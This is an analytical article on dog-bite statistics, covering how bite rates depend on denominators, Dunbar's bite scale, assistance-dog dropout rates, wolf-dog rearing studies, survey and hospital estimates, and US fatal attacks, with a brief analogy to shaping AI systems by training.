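# Dog Bites and Working-Dog Failures as a Measure of How Reliable Domestication Is

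## What bite records and training dropout rates measure

The dog, *Canis familiaris*, descends from the wolf and is the oldest domestic animal. Over thousands of years people have bred dogs to live in their homes and to work as herders, guards, hunters, guides for blind people and searchers for explosives. Most dogs do this without hurting anyone, but some bite. Caffrey, Rock and colleagues (2019), in *Insights about the Epidemiology of Dog Bites in a Canadian City*, quote a World Health Organization estimate of tens of millions of dog-bite injuries a year worldwide. Many dogs that organisations breed for skilled work fail to qualify. Bites and training failures are the main evidence on how reliably domestication produces an animal that behaves as people want.

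People ask the same question about artificial intelligence, because developers shape AI systems somewhat as breeders and trainers shape dogs, by selecting and rewarding behaviour rather than specifying it in detail. Dogs still bite after living with people for so long, and their failure rate may hint at what such methods can achieve and how much failure people should accept from a system far more capable than a dog.

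### Four sources of safety

A bite happens when a dog that is willing to bite reaches a person. Dogs inherit some readiness to threaten and some tolerance of handling, and breeding has shifted both in ways that make them less willing to bite. Rearing and training, from early contact with people to lessons in coming when called, build on that inherited disposition. Supervision and restraint, such as an adult in the room, a lead, a muzzle or a fence, prevent bites even by dogs that would otherwise bite. Removal takes known biters out of the population, usually when a vet puts the dog down at the owner's request or on an official's order.

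Many young dogs die because of how they behave, which is easy to overlook because any bite rate describes only the dogs that remain. In *Mortality Resulting from Undesirable Behaviours in Dogs Aged Three Years and under*, Yu, Wilson and colleagues (2021) examined the Australian veterinary records of 4,341 dogs that died at three or younger. They attributed 1,160 of the deaths to unwanted behaviour, or 29.7% of those with a stated cause, and aggression was the most common such behaviour. This total overstates the removal of dangerous dogs because it includes deaths from road accidents and attacks by other dogs. At least 237 of the 1,160 dogs died in one of those two ways without being euthanised. *Proportion and risk factors for death by euthanasia in dogs* reported a lower share for British dogs of all ages, with unwanted behaviour accounting for 7.3% of deaths by euthanasia.

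A bite rate therefore reflects all four sources of safety at once. A savage dog behind a locked gate and a gentle dog on a sofa both add nothing to the count. Owners also watch a dog more closely if they distrust it, so good supervision can mask bad temperament. Caffrey and colleagues studied Calgary, Canada, where the probability that a recorded incident was of medium or high severity fell between 2012 and 2017. The city licenses dogs, fines careless owners and pays for lessons in schools. Its dogs may have become gentler, its owners more careful, or its citizens quicker to report trivial incidents, and the totals alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

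### Per person, per dog, per encounter, per task

Incidence is the number of new events in a population over a period, such as bites per 1,000 people per year. The same bites can look alarming or negligible depending on the denominator, the number that divides the count.

In an invented town with 50,000 people and 10,000 dogs, dogs bite 500 times in a year. That is 10 bites per 1,000 people a year, so an average resident could expect one bite in a century. It is also 5 bites per 100 dog-years (a dog-year is one dog kept for one year), which sounds much worse, and at that rate the average dog would bite 0.6 times in a twelve-year life. If each dog has 20 close encounters with people a day, counting every stroke, feed and squeeze past in a hallway, the town's dogs have 73 million encounters a year and bite in about one of every 146,000, a lower failure rate than many machines have.

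A rate per task gives yet another result. Suppose 100 of the 500 bites were to vets and groomers, who handled the town's dogs 20,000 times that year. Their risk is one bite in 200 appointments, so a groomer who sees six dogs a day would be bitten about every seven weeks. Engineers call this a failure per demand, meaning the chance that a system fails on any one occasion when it is needed. It is usually the most informative figure for a working dog, because the handler needs to know how the dog will behave when it matters.

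All four calculations are correct, but they suit different purposes. A health service wants the rate per person, while an insurer or a legislator wants the rate per dog. The rate per encounter comes closest to measuring the dog's own reliability, but nobody can compute it from ordinary records, which leave out encounters without a bite. It also depends on how an encounter is defined. If only touching the dog counts, the town might have 2 encounters per dog per day instead of 20, and the rate would be ten times higher for the same number of bites. Even dog-years are hard to estimate in places where few owners license their animals. Calgary is useful to researchers partly because most owners there license their dogs.

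### Grading the wound and scoring the dog

A count of bites also gives a scratched knuckle the same weight as a severed artery. One remedy is to count only medically attended bites, those for which the victim sought treatment, but this leaves out most bites. *How many people have been bitten by dogs?* (Westgarth, Brooke and Christley, 2018) found that only a third of the bites people reported had needed any treatment. The other remedy is to grade every bite by the damage it did.

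The most familiar scale for grading dog bites, devised by the veterinarian and dog trainer Ian Dunbar, has six levels (*Dr. Ian Dunbar's Dog Bite Scale*). It grades the wound rather than how frightening the incident was. Dog Star Daily's *The Bite Scale* explains that people excuse behavior in a small dog that they would report in a large one, and that witnesses to the same event may describe it as a ferocious attack or as rough play.

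| Level | What the dog did | Dunbar's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threatened or snapped; teeth did not touch skin | Very good, with basic training |
| 2 | Teeth touched skin; at most shallow nicks, no puncture | Very good, with basic training |
| 3 | One to four punctures from one bite, none deeper than half the length of the dog's canine teeth | Fair to good, if the owner complies |
| 4 | One to four punctures from one bite, at least one of them deeper than that; perhaps bruising or tearing from holding on and shaking | Poor; keep the dog at home, away from guests and children, and muzzle it for trips to the vet |
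| 5 | Several level 4 bites, or several attacks with a level 4 bite in each | Euthanasia |
| 6 | Killed the victim | Euthanasia |

Dunbar's scale is based on bite inhibition, a dog's control over the force of its jaws. He treats a dog that snaps and misses, or touches without piercing the skin, as having held back when it could have done harm. He advises a complete programme of restraint for dogs at level 4 and euthanasia for those at levels 5 and 6, arguing that a dog that can never safely meet people has a wretched life in confinement.

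Dunbar adds that levels 1 and 2 make up well over 99% of incidents, but the evidence for this is thin. According to *Bite Scale Perspective*, a handout on the scale, the figure comes from hospital data in which 92.4% of "dog bite" cases scored 0 on an injury severity score and 7.5% scored 1. A score of 1 means a minor injury, which could easily include a shallow puncture, level 3 on Dunbar's scale. Snaps that touch nobody seldom send anyone to hospital, so the data would also miss most of them.

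Calgary's officers apply the scale to every complaint they investigate, and only about half of their incidents involving people fell in levels 1 and 2. The gap is probably due more to reporting than to Calgary's dogs, since few people call the city about a snap. Of 4,433 reports of aggression towards people or animals over six years, the officers confirmed 2,906 and closed the rest for reasons such as the victim changing their mind or never calling back. The true share of harmless incidents lies somewhere between the two sources' figures, but neither source can show where. The officers' version of the scale also differs from Dunbar's. It adds a level 3.5 for repeated shallow bites, and Caffrey and colleagues describe its dividing line between levels 3 and 4 as the full length of the canine tooth instead of half, so a "level 3" in one record may not match a "level 3" in another.

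Bite wounds provide no information about dogs that have not yet bitten, so researchers mostly assess those dogs with the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire, or C-BARQ, which Yuying Hsu and James Serpell developed in 2003. The dog's owner or handler answers its 100 items. The University of Pennsylvania's *About the C-BARQ* lists fourteen categories of behaviour that the answers measure, including aggression towards strangers, the owner and other dogs, several kinds of fear, trainability and excitability. On the aggression items, 0 means no visible sign of aggression and 4 means that the dog snaps, bites or tries to bite, according to *Influence of early life adversity and breed on aggression and fear*.

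The C-BARQ questionnaire uses the same words for the same behaviour, which the field badly needed because, according to *Factors associated with behavioral euthanasia in pet dogs*, different studies have counted barking, play bites and fatal attacks all as "aggression". But C-BARQ scores don't measure bite rates, since a dog that snaps at the air and a dog that draws blood both score 4. Averaging hides further differences, because a dog that growls faintly in four situations (scoring 1 each time) gets the same mean as a dog that bites in one situation and is placid in the others. The scores also depend on what owners notice and admit, and nearly every dog is scored by a different person.

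### What a dropout rate measures

Organisations that train working dogs also record a dropout rate, the share of dogs entering a programme that never qualify. This rate is often very high. Bray, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes*, followed 3,569 Labradors, golden retrievers and crosses of the two that Canine Companions for Independence, an American charity, had bred to help disabled people. The charity released 2,132 of them, or 60%, for behavioural reasons.

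The listed reasons for release include distractibility, anxiety, fear and sensitivity. A dog with any of these can make a good pet, so a 60% release rate does not mean that domestication failed in 60% of the dogs. In the statistical model that Bray and colleagues built from C-BARQ answers, persistent barking was the strongest predictor of release. Aggression towards strangers was the weakest of the 31 traits, possibly because dogs from these lines show so little of it. The model predicted failures better than successes. Its predictions were correct for 92% of the dogs it rated least likely to graduate, but only 62% of those it rated most likely.

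A dropout rate also depends on which dogs are counted and from what stage. Bray and colleagues left out dogs that the charity kept for breeding or released on medical grounds alone, and they included only dogs whose volunteer raisers had filled in a questionnaire when the dog was around one year old. Excluding the breeding dogs raises the dropout rate, assuming the charity breeds from its better animals, while excluding the medical releases lowers it.

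The dropout rate depends most on how strict the programme is. Suppose two schools receive identical groups of puppies, a tenth of which would be unsafe in service. The strict school rejects 90% of the unsafe dogs and half of the sound ones, so its dropout rate is 54% and about 2% of its graduates are unsafe. The lenient school rejects half of the unsafe dogs and a tenth of the sound ones, so its dropout rate is 14% and about 6% of its graduates are unsafe. The strict school has the higher dropout rate but produces safer graduates. A high dropout rate does show that breeding and rearing alone do not reliably produce dogs that meet the school's standard, but a bite rate corresponds to how often graduates fail at work.

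### The missing wolves

Dog bite rates alone can't show how much of a dog's safety is inherited, because there is no comparable rate for wolves. Measuring one would require thousands of pet wolves, reared like dogs, kept on the same leads and behind the same fences, and removed as promptly if they bit. Nobody keeps wolves as household pets in such numbers. The nearest substitute is a set of small experiments in which researchers raised wolf and dog pups in the same way.

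The most careful hand-raising study took place in Budapest. *Species-Specific Differences and Similarities in the Behavior of Hand-Raised Dog and Wolf Pups* (Gácsi, Topál and colleagues, 2005) describes 13 wolves from an animal park and 11 mongrel puppies from shelters. Human foster parents took each pup from its mother four to six days after birth, before its eyes opened, and stayed with it around the clock for the first months. The pups slept beside their carers, rode in pouches on public transport, went to university lectures and often met strangers. This was far more human contact than an ordinary puppy gets.

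At three, four and five weeks, the team tested each pup twice in a day. The pup spent five minutes alone in a box, and then a woman it knew lifted it out and carried it to a room where its carer sat beside something else, such as a bottle of milk, an adult dog or a stranger. After five more minutes, the woman walked up slowly, caught the pup and picked it up. The researchers recorded whether it growled or tried to bite her on either occasion. The dogs never did in 99 interactions. The wolves did in 29 of 112 (26%), and 9 of the 13 wolves did so at least once. Wolves also shied away from her 19 times in 106, and dogs once in 98.

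These are true per-encounter rates, which are rare and valuable. Because the rearing was the same, the difference very probably has a large inherited part. The dogs' perfect record is limited evidence, though. An event that never occurs in 99 independent trials could still have a real frequency as high as about 3%, and repeated tests on eleven puppies are not independent. A three-week-old's growl is also quite different from an adult's bite.

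Later work from the same programme followed pups to 24 weeks and found a less absolute contrast. In *Comparing the tractability of young hand-raised wolves (Canis lupus) and dogs*, Ujfalussy, Virányi and colleagues (2020) had an experimenter try to take back a paper ball. Four of 16 wolves turned aggressive. None of the dogs did, including a group of pets raised by their own mothers, so dogs evidently did not need hand-raising to behave well in this test. At 12 weeks the wolves tried to bite a person brushing them more often than the dogs did, but by 16 weeks the dogs were biting more as well and the gap had shrunk. Ujfalussy and colleagues suspect that the species differ most when a person keeps the animal from something it wants.

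Affection does not seem to separate dogs from wolves. *Bonded by nature*, a study of trainers who work with both animals, reports equally strong bonds with dogs and wolves of similar upbringing, and in some of the Budapest tests, wolf pups stayed close to their carers just as the dogs did. A wolf can be attached to people and still be dangerous to keep in a home.

The comparison has another weakness that testing more pups would not fix. Ujfalussy and colleagues point out that wolves have also lived under human pressure since domestication began, which has probably favoured fearful ones. Today's wolves may therefore be warier of people than the animals that first became dogs. If so, the gap between wolves and dogs overstates the effect of domestication.

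## How many people dogs bite

The Budapest researchers could watch every encounter between a pup and a person, but nobody can do that for millions of pet dogs. Estimates of how many people dogs bite have to come from surveys, official reports and hospital records. The best-known estimate is that dogs bite 4.5 million Americans a year. The American Veterinary Medical Association's poster *Dog Bites by the Numbers* (2024) still gives this figure, next to a count of 84 to 89 million dogs, but the bite figure comes from a telephone survey that ended in early 2003.

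### Where the 4.5 million comes from

In 1994, interviewers for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called random telephone numbers and spoke to one adult in each of 5,238 households. From the answers, Sacks, Kresnow and Houston (1996) estimated in *Dog bites* that dogs had bitten 4,494,083 people in a year, or 18 per 1,000 people, and that 756,701 of those bitten, or 3 per 1,000 people, had needed medical attention.

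Those seven-digit totals are far less precise than they look. According to the National Canine Research Council's *Dog bites*, a critique by an American dog-advocacy body, the households reported 186 bites, 38 of which led to treatment. On average, each reported bite stood for about 24,000 nationwide, and each treated bite for about 20,000. Every national poll multiplies like this, and a random sample of 5,000 households can describe a large country well, so the council is a little unfair to call these "enormous leaps". The main weakness is that the sample contained so few bites. The 95% confidence interval for adults ran from 12.1 to 20.0 bites per 1,000, so that estimate could be wrong by about a quarter in either direction. The margin of error for treated bites is wider still, because there were only 38.

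The CDC repeated the survey in 2001–2003 with 9,684 households, and a second paper called *Dog bites* (Gilchrist, Sacks and colleagues, 2008) reported the results. This time 157 adults said a dog had bitten them in the past year, and adults reported 79 bitten children in their homes. Weighted to match the population, those answers gave an estimate of 3,582,600 adults and 789,300 children under 15. The survey had no data on people aged 15 to 17, so the team assumed they were bitten at the same rate as 10- to 14-year-olds and added 149,400. The total was 4,521,300 people, or 15.8 per 1,000. The estimate of 885,000 medically attended bites is based on 31 adults and 20 children, plus the same assumption about teenagers.

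Some writers quote 4.7 million instead of 4.5 million, mostly because of how they count people aged 15 to 17, whom both surveys left out. The 1994 total is 4.49 million without them and 4.7 million with an allowance for them, so "4.5 million" can mean either the 1994 total without them or the 2001–2003 total with them. Compared on the same basis, the rate fell from 18.2 to 15.8 per 1,000 between the surveys, with all of the fall among children. *Corrections* (2015), a notice in *American Family Physician*, withdrew the journal's statement that Americans make 4.7 million emergency department visits a year for dog bites. The true number is about a thirteenth of that.

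Neither survey defined a bite. Interviewers in both introduced the topic with "One injury problem that we know little about is dog bites" and then asked whether a dog had bitten anyone in the household in the past 12 months. Some people might have reported a nip that left no mark, while others might not. Gilchrist and colleagues accept that harmless bites may have inflated their estimate of injuries. People can also forget a minor bite from ten months ago or mistakenly include a frightening one from fourteen months ago. Parents answered for their children and may not have known about every bite. Only 48% of eligible households took part in the later survey. Those that did resembled the census population quite closely, but nobody knows whether people who had been bitten were more willing to stay on the phone.

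The national average also combines people with very different exposure to dogs. In 2001–2003, the bite rate was 7.2 per 1,000 among adults with no dog at home, 29.7 among those with one dog and 34.3 among those with two or more. The interviewers did not ask whose dog had bitten them. Owners' own dogs must account for some of the higher rate, but owners may also be more relaxed around other people's dogs.

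### Thirteen people in Cheshire

Britain had no comparable survey until 2015, when veterinary students knocked on the doors of 1,280 households in a semirural town in Cheshire, in north-west England. Westgarth and colleagues received completed questionnaires from 694 people. Thirteen of them said a dog had bitten them in the past 12 months, a rate of 18.7 per 1,000 people a year.

Westgarth and colleagues note that this rate almost exactly matches the American surveys. Some of that agreement is probably luck. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11.0 to 31.8, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% below the later American figure to twice that figure. The sample also had no children under five and many older people, and it came from north-west England, which has the country's highest rate of hospital admissions for dog bites.

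The same questionnaire allows a rough check. The 694 people remembered 301 bites over their whole lives, and their age bands suggest an average age of about 53. That is roughly 8 bites per 1,000 people per year, less than half the rate for the past year alone. People surely forget childhood nips, which would explain much of the gap. Some of the thirteen may also have counted a bite that was more than a year old, and in a group that small, three or four such errors would change the rate a lot.

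The 172 people who had ever been bitten each described one incident. In 54.7% of cases they had never met the dog before. A third of the bites needed treatment, compared with 17% to 20% in the American surveys. This doesn't show that British dogs bite harder, because the Americans reported bites from the past year, while the Cheshire respondents could choose one from any time in their lives, and a bite that needed stitches is easier to remember.

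### Bites that never reach a register

Local authorities often rely on reported bites, which give far lower rates than surveys do. Beck and Jones (1985), in *Unreported dog bites in children*, questioned more than 3,200 schoolchildren in one Pennsylvania county in early 1981. Among children up to 14, 17.3% said a dog had bitten them during 1980. The county's official rate for roughly the same ages was 0.47%, about 37 times lower.

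The true gap was probably smaller. If dogs really bit about 16% of children every year, most teenagers should have been bitten by the time they left school, yet only 46% of the whole sample had ever been bitten. Some children had probably misdated older bites to 1980, and a few may have been bitten several times. But even if the real rate was only 24.5 per 1,000, as the 1994 telephone survey found among children, the county's records would still have included no more than a fifth of the bites.

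Strays accounted for 310 of the 1,532 bites that children attributed to any kind of dog in Beck and Jones's study, or 20%, the same share as in other studies of reported bites. Beck and Jones also argued that official lists exaggerate the part played by strays, but they compared the 20% from other studies with 9.5%, which is the share of all children in their own study whom a stray or unknown dog had bitten. Their data do support the weaker claim that registers built from medical reports overrepresent strays. Half of the children bitten by strays saw a doctor, compared with 29% of those bitten by the family dog, so strays accounted for 26% of the treated bites.

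Researchers can estimate what a register misses without running a survey by using capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count wild animals. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back, and later see what share of a second catch carries tags. For dog bites, two lists of victims replace the two catches. If one list has n₁ names, the other has n₂, and m names appear on both, the estimated total is

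N = (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

Suppose a hospital lists 200 victims and the animal control office lists 150, with 60 people on both lists. The hospital's list then includes 40% of the victims on animal control's list. If it also includes 40% of all victims, there are 500 victims in total. The two lists together include 290 different people, so 210 victims are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect a person's chance of being on the other, but hospital staff often call animal control. Suppose 20 of the 60 shared names had reached animal control this way. Without those calls, animal control would have had 130 names, 40 of them shared, and the estimate would have been 650 instead of 500. Such calls therefore make the estimate too low. Clerical mistakes that hide matches make it too high. If misspelt names had hidden 10 of the 60 matches, the formula would have given 600.

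Chang, McMahon and colleagues (1997), in *Dog bite incidence in the city of Pittsburgh*, used three lists of bite victims for 1993, drawn from hospitals, animal control, and police and victims. A victim can appear on these lists in seven combinations. A log-linear model, which treats the logarithm of each combination's count as a sum of separate effects, can use the seven counts to estimate how many victims are on no list, while allowing for pairs of lists that pass cases to each other. The estimate still depends on an assumption that the data cannot test, usually that any two lists overlap as strongly among people on the third list as among people missing from it.

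The three lists contained 790 bites, and the model added an estimated 1,388 unreported ones. By that estimate, about 36% of Pittsburgh's bites were on a list, and the total rate was 58.9 per 10,000 residents.

That is 5.9 per 1,000, about a third of the national survey's rate for the following year. The most likely reason is that capture-recapture cannot detect people who would never report a minor bite, since they have no chance of being on any list. Pittsburgh's dogs may also have been better behaved than most. The Pittsburgh rate lies between the survey's 3 treated bites and 18 total bites per 1,000, and it probably covers bites serious enough for the victim to consider telling someone.

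New York City requires anyone who knows of a dog bite to report it to the health department, but many bites go unreported. The NYC Health Department's *Preventing Dog Bite-Related Injuries among New York City Residents* (2017) counted 6,373 emergency department visits for dog bites in 2014, while the department received only 3,300 bite reports in 2015. Reports reached a ten-year peak of 3,814 in 2024, according to the NYC Health Department's *Understanding Dog Bites to New York City Residents* (2026). That is 45 per 100,000 residents, about a thirty-fifth of the rate in the last national survey. Medical providers treated at least 77% of the reported bites, compared with about a fifth of those in the survey, so the city's reports mostly cover the more serious bites.

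### What hospital records add and hide

Hospitals record the dog bites they treat every year, whether or not anyone reports them to the city, so their data are much better for following trends. However, hospitals treat only a small share of bites. CDC researchers estimated that emergency departments treated 368,245 people for dog bites in 2001, according to AVMA's *CDC releases epidemiologic survey of dog bites in 2001*. That is about 8% of the people bitten, based on the 2001–2003 telephone survey. In 2008, about 2.5% of emergency patients with dog bites were admitted to the hospital, according to HCUP, the federal government's hospital data project. By these estimates, of every 1,000 Americans bitten by a dog, roughly 196 seek treatment, 81 go to an emergency department and 2 are admitted.

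The rate of US emergency visits for dog bites changed little between 2005 and 2018. *The changing epidemiology of dog bite injuries in the United States, 2005–2018* reports 321,694 visits in 2005 (108.9 per 100,000 people) and 349,961 in 2018 (107.0 per 100,000). The count peaked at 370,187 in 2016. The estimated rate also depends on the data source. *US estimates for dog bite injuries presenting to emergency departments* used a different sample of visits and found about 135 per 100,000 for 2002–2017, roughly a quarter more.

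National emergency visits for dog bites declined from 2016 to 2021 and then climbed above their earlier levels, according to CDC data cited by the NYC Health Department. *Dog bite incidents by state*, an article by the radio station 99.5 The Word using CDC data compiled by the campaign group DogsBite.org, puts the increase from 2018 to 2023 at 15%. If correct, this means the 2023 total was about 400,000. *A record number of Californians are visiting emergency rooms for dog bites* (Reese, 2024) reported that emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths from dog bites in California had all reached new highs after the pandemic lockdowns.

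Hospital admissions are a less reliable guide, because they also depend on how doctors decide to treat a wound. The American admission rate for dog bites rose by 55% over the 16 years to 2008, from 2.0 to 3.1 per 100,000 people. Emergency visits were about 333,000 a year in both 1992–1994 and 2008, even though the population had grown. Either the wounds became worse or doctors became more willing to admit patients, perhaps for surgery or intravenous antibiotics.

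England has seen a larger rise. Hospital attendances for dog-related injuries increased by 88% between 2007 and 2021–22, according to BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference for doctors. Admissions rose only among adults, whose rate tripled between 1998 and 2018 while the rate for children stayed level. If dogs had simply become more aggressive, admissions of children should have risen too. More adults may be handling difficult dogs, or surgeons may now admit adults with hand wounds that they once stitched and sent home. Parents may also have become more careful. Admission totals don't show which of these matters most. They also include injuries other than bites, because the English category is "bites and strikes". Westgarth and colleagues note that people often misreport its total of 6,743 admissions a year as dog bites.

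### Bites per dog-year

All of these rates measure people's risk of being bitten, so measuring how often dogs bite requires a rate per dog-year. For the 1994 American survey, the National Canine Research Council uses a count of about 52 million dogs. Britain had about 8.5 million dogs and 65 million people around the time of the Cheshire survey. *Emergency Department Visits and Inpatient Stays Involving Dog Bites, 2008* (Holmquist and Elixhauser, 2010) gives 77.5 million American dogs, and LER Magazine's *Dog Bites of the Lower Extremity Treated at Hospital Emergency Departments* quotes a count of 77 million for the end of 2016.

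| Place and year | What is counted | People | Dogs | Per 100 dog-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1994 | Bitten | 4.49 million | 52 million | 8.6 |
| United States, 1994 | Bitten and treated | 0.76 million | 52 million | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom, 2015, at the Cheshire rate | Bitten | 1.22 million | 8.5 million | 14.3 |
| United Kingdom, 2015, at the Cheshire rate | Bitten and treated | 0.40 million | 8.5 million | 4.7 |
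| United States, 2008 | Emergency visits | 333,235 | 77.5 million | 0.43 |
| United States, 2016 | Emergency visits | 370,187 | 77 million | 0.48 |

The British rows apply one town's answers to the whole country. The confidence interval for the Cheshire rate alone gives a total of 8.4 to 24.3 bites per 100 dog-years, so the difference between the British and American figures may not be real.

At the American rate for 1994, the average dog would bite about one person in a twelve-year life, and one victim would seek treatment for about every 69 dog-years. Some dogs bite repeatedly and many never bite anyone, so 8.6 bites per 100 dog-years does not mean that 8.6% of dogs bite each year. The National Canine Research Council correctly calls its own version of that figure, 9%, an upper limit, but its limit for treated bites, 1% of dogs, is too low, since its own numbers give about 1.5%. The surveys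 also count people instead of bites, so someone bitten three times in a year appears once.

A bite rate should use a dog count from the same year as the bites. The poster's 4.5 million people were bitten in 2001–2003, but its count of 84 to 89 million dogs is from about two decades later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5.1 to 5.4 bites per 100 dog-years, an apparent fall of about 40% since 1994. The emergency visit rates in the table, which use dog counts from matching years, show no such fall.

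Dog counts are also uncertain, and much of the reported rise in dog ownership may come from switching between surveys. *Emergency department visits for dog bite injuries in Missouri municipalities* reports that the national rate of emergency visits fell slightly after 2010 while the share of households with a dog rose from about 39% to 54%, which would mean less harm per dog. But the veterinary association still put the share at 38.4% at the end of 2016. A different survey, the National Pet Owners Survey, counted 69 million dog-owning households for 2021–2022, or roughly 54%.

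If American dogs in 1994 averaged 20 close encounters with people a day, as assumed for the invented town, they bit someone in about one of every 85,000 encounters.

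## Deaths from dog attacks

Dog bites very rarely kill. In the 2000s they killed about 26 Americans a year, or roughly one in every 177,000 people bitten, based on the last national survey's estimate of bites. Deaths are still the best-documented failures of pet dogs, because coroners investigate them, police usually do too, and reporters often cover them, while most bites are never recorded.

### Building a record of 256 deaths

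Patronek, Sacks and colleagues (2013), in *Co-occurrence of potentially preventable factors in 256 dog bite–related fatalities*, examined every fatal dog attack they could find in the United States from 2000 to 2009. They counted only deaths caused by physical injury from the bites, which left out people who died of an infected wound or a fall.

Earlier American studies had taken their details from news reports. Patronek and colleagues used the news only to find cases, through a daily internet search, and then sought details from people who had investigated them. They interviewed a detective or other law enforcement officer for 177 of the deaths, an animal control officer for 44, and someone else who knew the case, such as a vet or a prosecutor, for 24. They could not interview anyone for the remaining 11. In about 20 cases, press reports left the cause of death unclear, so the team asked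 the medical examiner or coroner. If a case led to criminal charges, they waited until it closed before interviewing the investigator.

These interviews often contradicted the newspapers, which in 16 of the deaths had named dogs that took no part in the attack. Until 2007 the team could also check its list against national death data, and each year it found about five deaths that coroners attributed to dog attacks but that were recorded there under another cause.

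Two people then separately coded the same 50 case reports on 19 questions, such as where the dog lived and whether anyone could have stepped in, and agreed on 96% of the answers. This high agreement shows that they understood the reports in the same way, but the reports themselves may have been inaccurate or incomplete. The detectives who supplied the facts mostly knew little about dogs, and some lost interest in a dog's history once they saw no prospect of a prosecution.

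The National Canine Research Council, the advocacy body that criticised the national bite survey, paid for much of the study. Two of the five authors worked there, and one of them coded most of the cases alone. The council opposes laws that single out breeds, so it had a stake in finding that owners were to blame. The study established the dogs' breed in only 45 of the deaths, so it is a much better source on owners and victims than on breeds.

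### What the deaths had in common

The team looked for seven factors that it considered preventable.

| Factor | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No able-bodied person near enough to step in | 223 | 87.1% |
| Victim did not know the dog, or was often around it without friendly contact | 218 | 85.2% |
| Owner had not neutered the dog | 216 | 84.4% |
| Victim unable, or possibly unable, to behave appropriately around a dog | 198 | 77.4% |
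| Owner kept the dog away from regular, friendly human contact | 195 | 76.2% |
| Owner had already let the dog endanger people, for example by letting it roam | 96 | 37.5% |
| Owner had abused or neglected the dog | 54 | 21.1% |

Patronek and colleagues distinguish a "resident dog", which lives apart from people, from a "family dog". Of the 195 deaths involving resident dogs, 74 involved dogs kept on a chain, 68 dogs shut in a yard, pen or room, and 30 dogs that roamed. In one case a two-year-old wandered over to a dog that had spent twelve years with the same owner, chained in the yard in summer and confined to the basement in winter. The dog had lived there far longer than the child but had probably had little chance to get used to children.

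Four or more of the seven factors were present in 206 deaths, or 80.5%. Patronek and colleagues call this co-occurrence their most striking finding, but five of the factors are so common that they would overlap by chance. If the seven factors occurred independently at the rates in the table, about 87% of the deaths would have had at least four. The actual figure is slightly lower, so the overlap is not evidence that the factors are more dangerous in combination.

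### The missing comparison group

The study contains only dogs that killed someone. To know whether a factor raises the risk, researchers also need to know how common it is among dogs that did not. Suppose a share p of the deaths involved dogs with some factor, and a share q of all dogs have it. Dogs with the factor are then more dangerous than other dogs by this ratio:

Relative risk = p(1 − q) ÷ q(1 − p)

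Unneutered dogs were involved in 84.4% of the deaths. If 30% of American dogs were unneutered, they would be nearly 13 times as likely as neutered dogs to be involved in a death. If 60% were, they would be 3.6 times as likely, and if 84% were, the two groups would be about equally likely. The study does not give the share of American dogs that are unneutered, or the equivalent figure for any other factor in the table.

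It does offer one comparison, on the number of dogs. At least two dogs were at or near the scene in 82% of the deaths, while only 38% of dog-owning households have more than one dog. But each dog in a household could attack, so the better comparison is with the share of dogs that live with another dog, which the same survey figures imply is at least 60%. The 82% also includes neighbours' dogs, so the true gap is much smaller than the one between 82% and 38%.

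Even a well-chosen comparison group would not separate the possible causes. People who want a guard dog may choose a male, leave him unneutered and chain him outside, and any of those choices might be what makes him dangerous. In the deaths caused by resident dogs, 93% of the owners had not neutered the dogs, compared with 60% in the deaths caused by family dogs. Patronek and colleagues accept that neutering may only be correlated with other factors that matter more.

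The most common factor, the absence of anyone who could help, probably has little to do with why a dog attacks. If an adult pulls the dog away and the victim survives, the attack is not in the study. The study can't measure how much a rescuer helps because it doesn't compare fatal attacks with severe attacks that people survived. It also can't show which dogs are dangerous, since it doesn't compare dogs that killed with dogs that never bit. It shows only that supervision was almost always missing when a dog killed someone, and that in at least 96 cases the owner had some warning.

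### Who dies

Very young children are the group most at risk. Of the 256 victims, 116 were under five, 35 were aged five to nine and only 9 were aged ten to fourteen. Thirty were babies under a year old, and 21 of those were less than 90 days old, so the daily risk was about seven times as high in the first three months as in the rest of the first year. Another 36 victims were over 69. Among the older victims whom the team judged unable to behave appropriately around a dog, two-thirds had been drinking or taking drugs, and most of the others had dementia or uncontrolled seizures.

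The number of dogs involved also varies with the victim's age, because a healthy adult can often fight off one dog but not three. A single dog killed 26 of the 30 babies, while several dogs together killed 63 of the 96 victims aged 15 or over.

Victims in Italy were older. Iarussi, Sessa and colleagues (2025), in *Fatal Dog Attacks in Italy (2009–2025)*, found 54 deaths. Of the victims, 23 were over 64, 12 were under five, and only five were aged between 5 and 39. Two-thirds of the attacks took place in a home or private garden, and owned dogs caused 50 of the 54 deaths.

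The Italian cases also cast doubt on how much an adult's presence helps. At least one parent was in the household in seven of the twelve deaths of small children, and two of the children were in an adult's arms when the dog attacked. Iarussi and colleagues suggest that a baby's size, jerky movements and high-pitched cries can set off hunting behaviour, in which a dog approaches silently, grips and does not let go. Patronek and colleagues instead describe a frightened dog that cannot get away and defends itself. The difference matters for prevention because friendly contact with people should make a dog less fearful but might do nothing to stop it treating a newborn as prey. Neither study settles the question, since the Italian explanation rests on newspaper accounts and on injuries described in other cases, and the American one on what detectives learned afterwards.

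### The American rise

American deaths were increasing slowly before 2010. Langley (2009), in *Human fatalities resulting from dog attacks in the United States, 1979-2005*, found an average of about 19 a year in federal records and thought that both the number and the rate were rising. Xu and Miniño (2023), in *Number of Deaths Resulting from Being Bitten or Struck by a Dog*, counted 468 deaths from 2011 to 2021, or 43 a year. The yearly total was lowest in 2016, at 31, and rose from 35 in 2018 to 81 in 2021. That rise is far too large to be chance, because a yearly count that averages 35 would normally vary by only about six either way.

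Deaths remained high after 2021. *Animal-Related Fatalities in the United States (2018-2023)* (Langley and Kearney, 2025) attributes 26.2% of 1,604 deaths to dogs, or about 420 over the six years. *Overview of Dog Bite Statistics in the United States*, by Rosenberg & Gluck, a law firm that represents bite victims, gives 226 for the first four years, from the same federal database. That leaves about 194 for 2022 and 2023, or 97 a year. The firm has an interest in alarming numbers, but the percentage rise it reports from 2018 to 2021 matches the federal counts exactly.

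| Period | Deaths a year | People (millions) | Dogs (millions) | Deaths per million people | Deaths per million dog-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009, average | 25.6 | 295.5 | 68.8 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 2018 | 35 | 327 | 77 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 81 | 331 | 84–89 | 0.24 | 0.91–0.96 |

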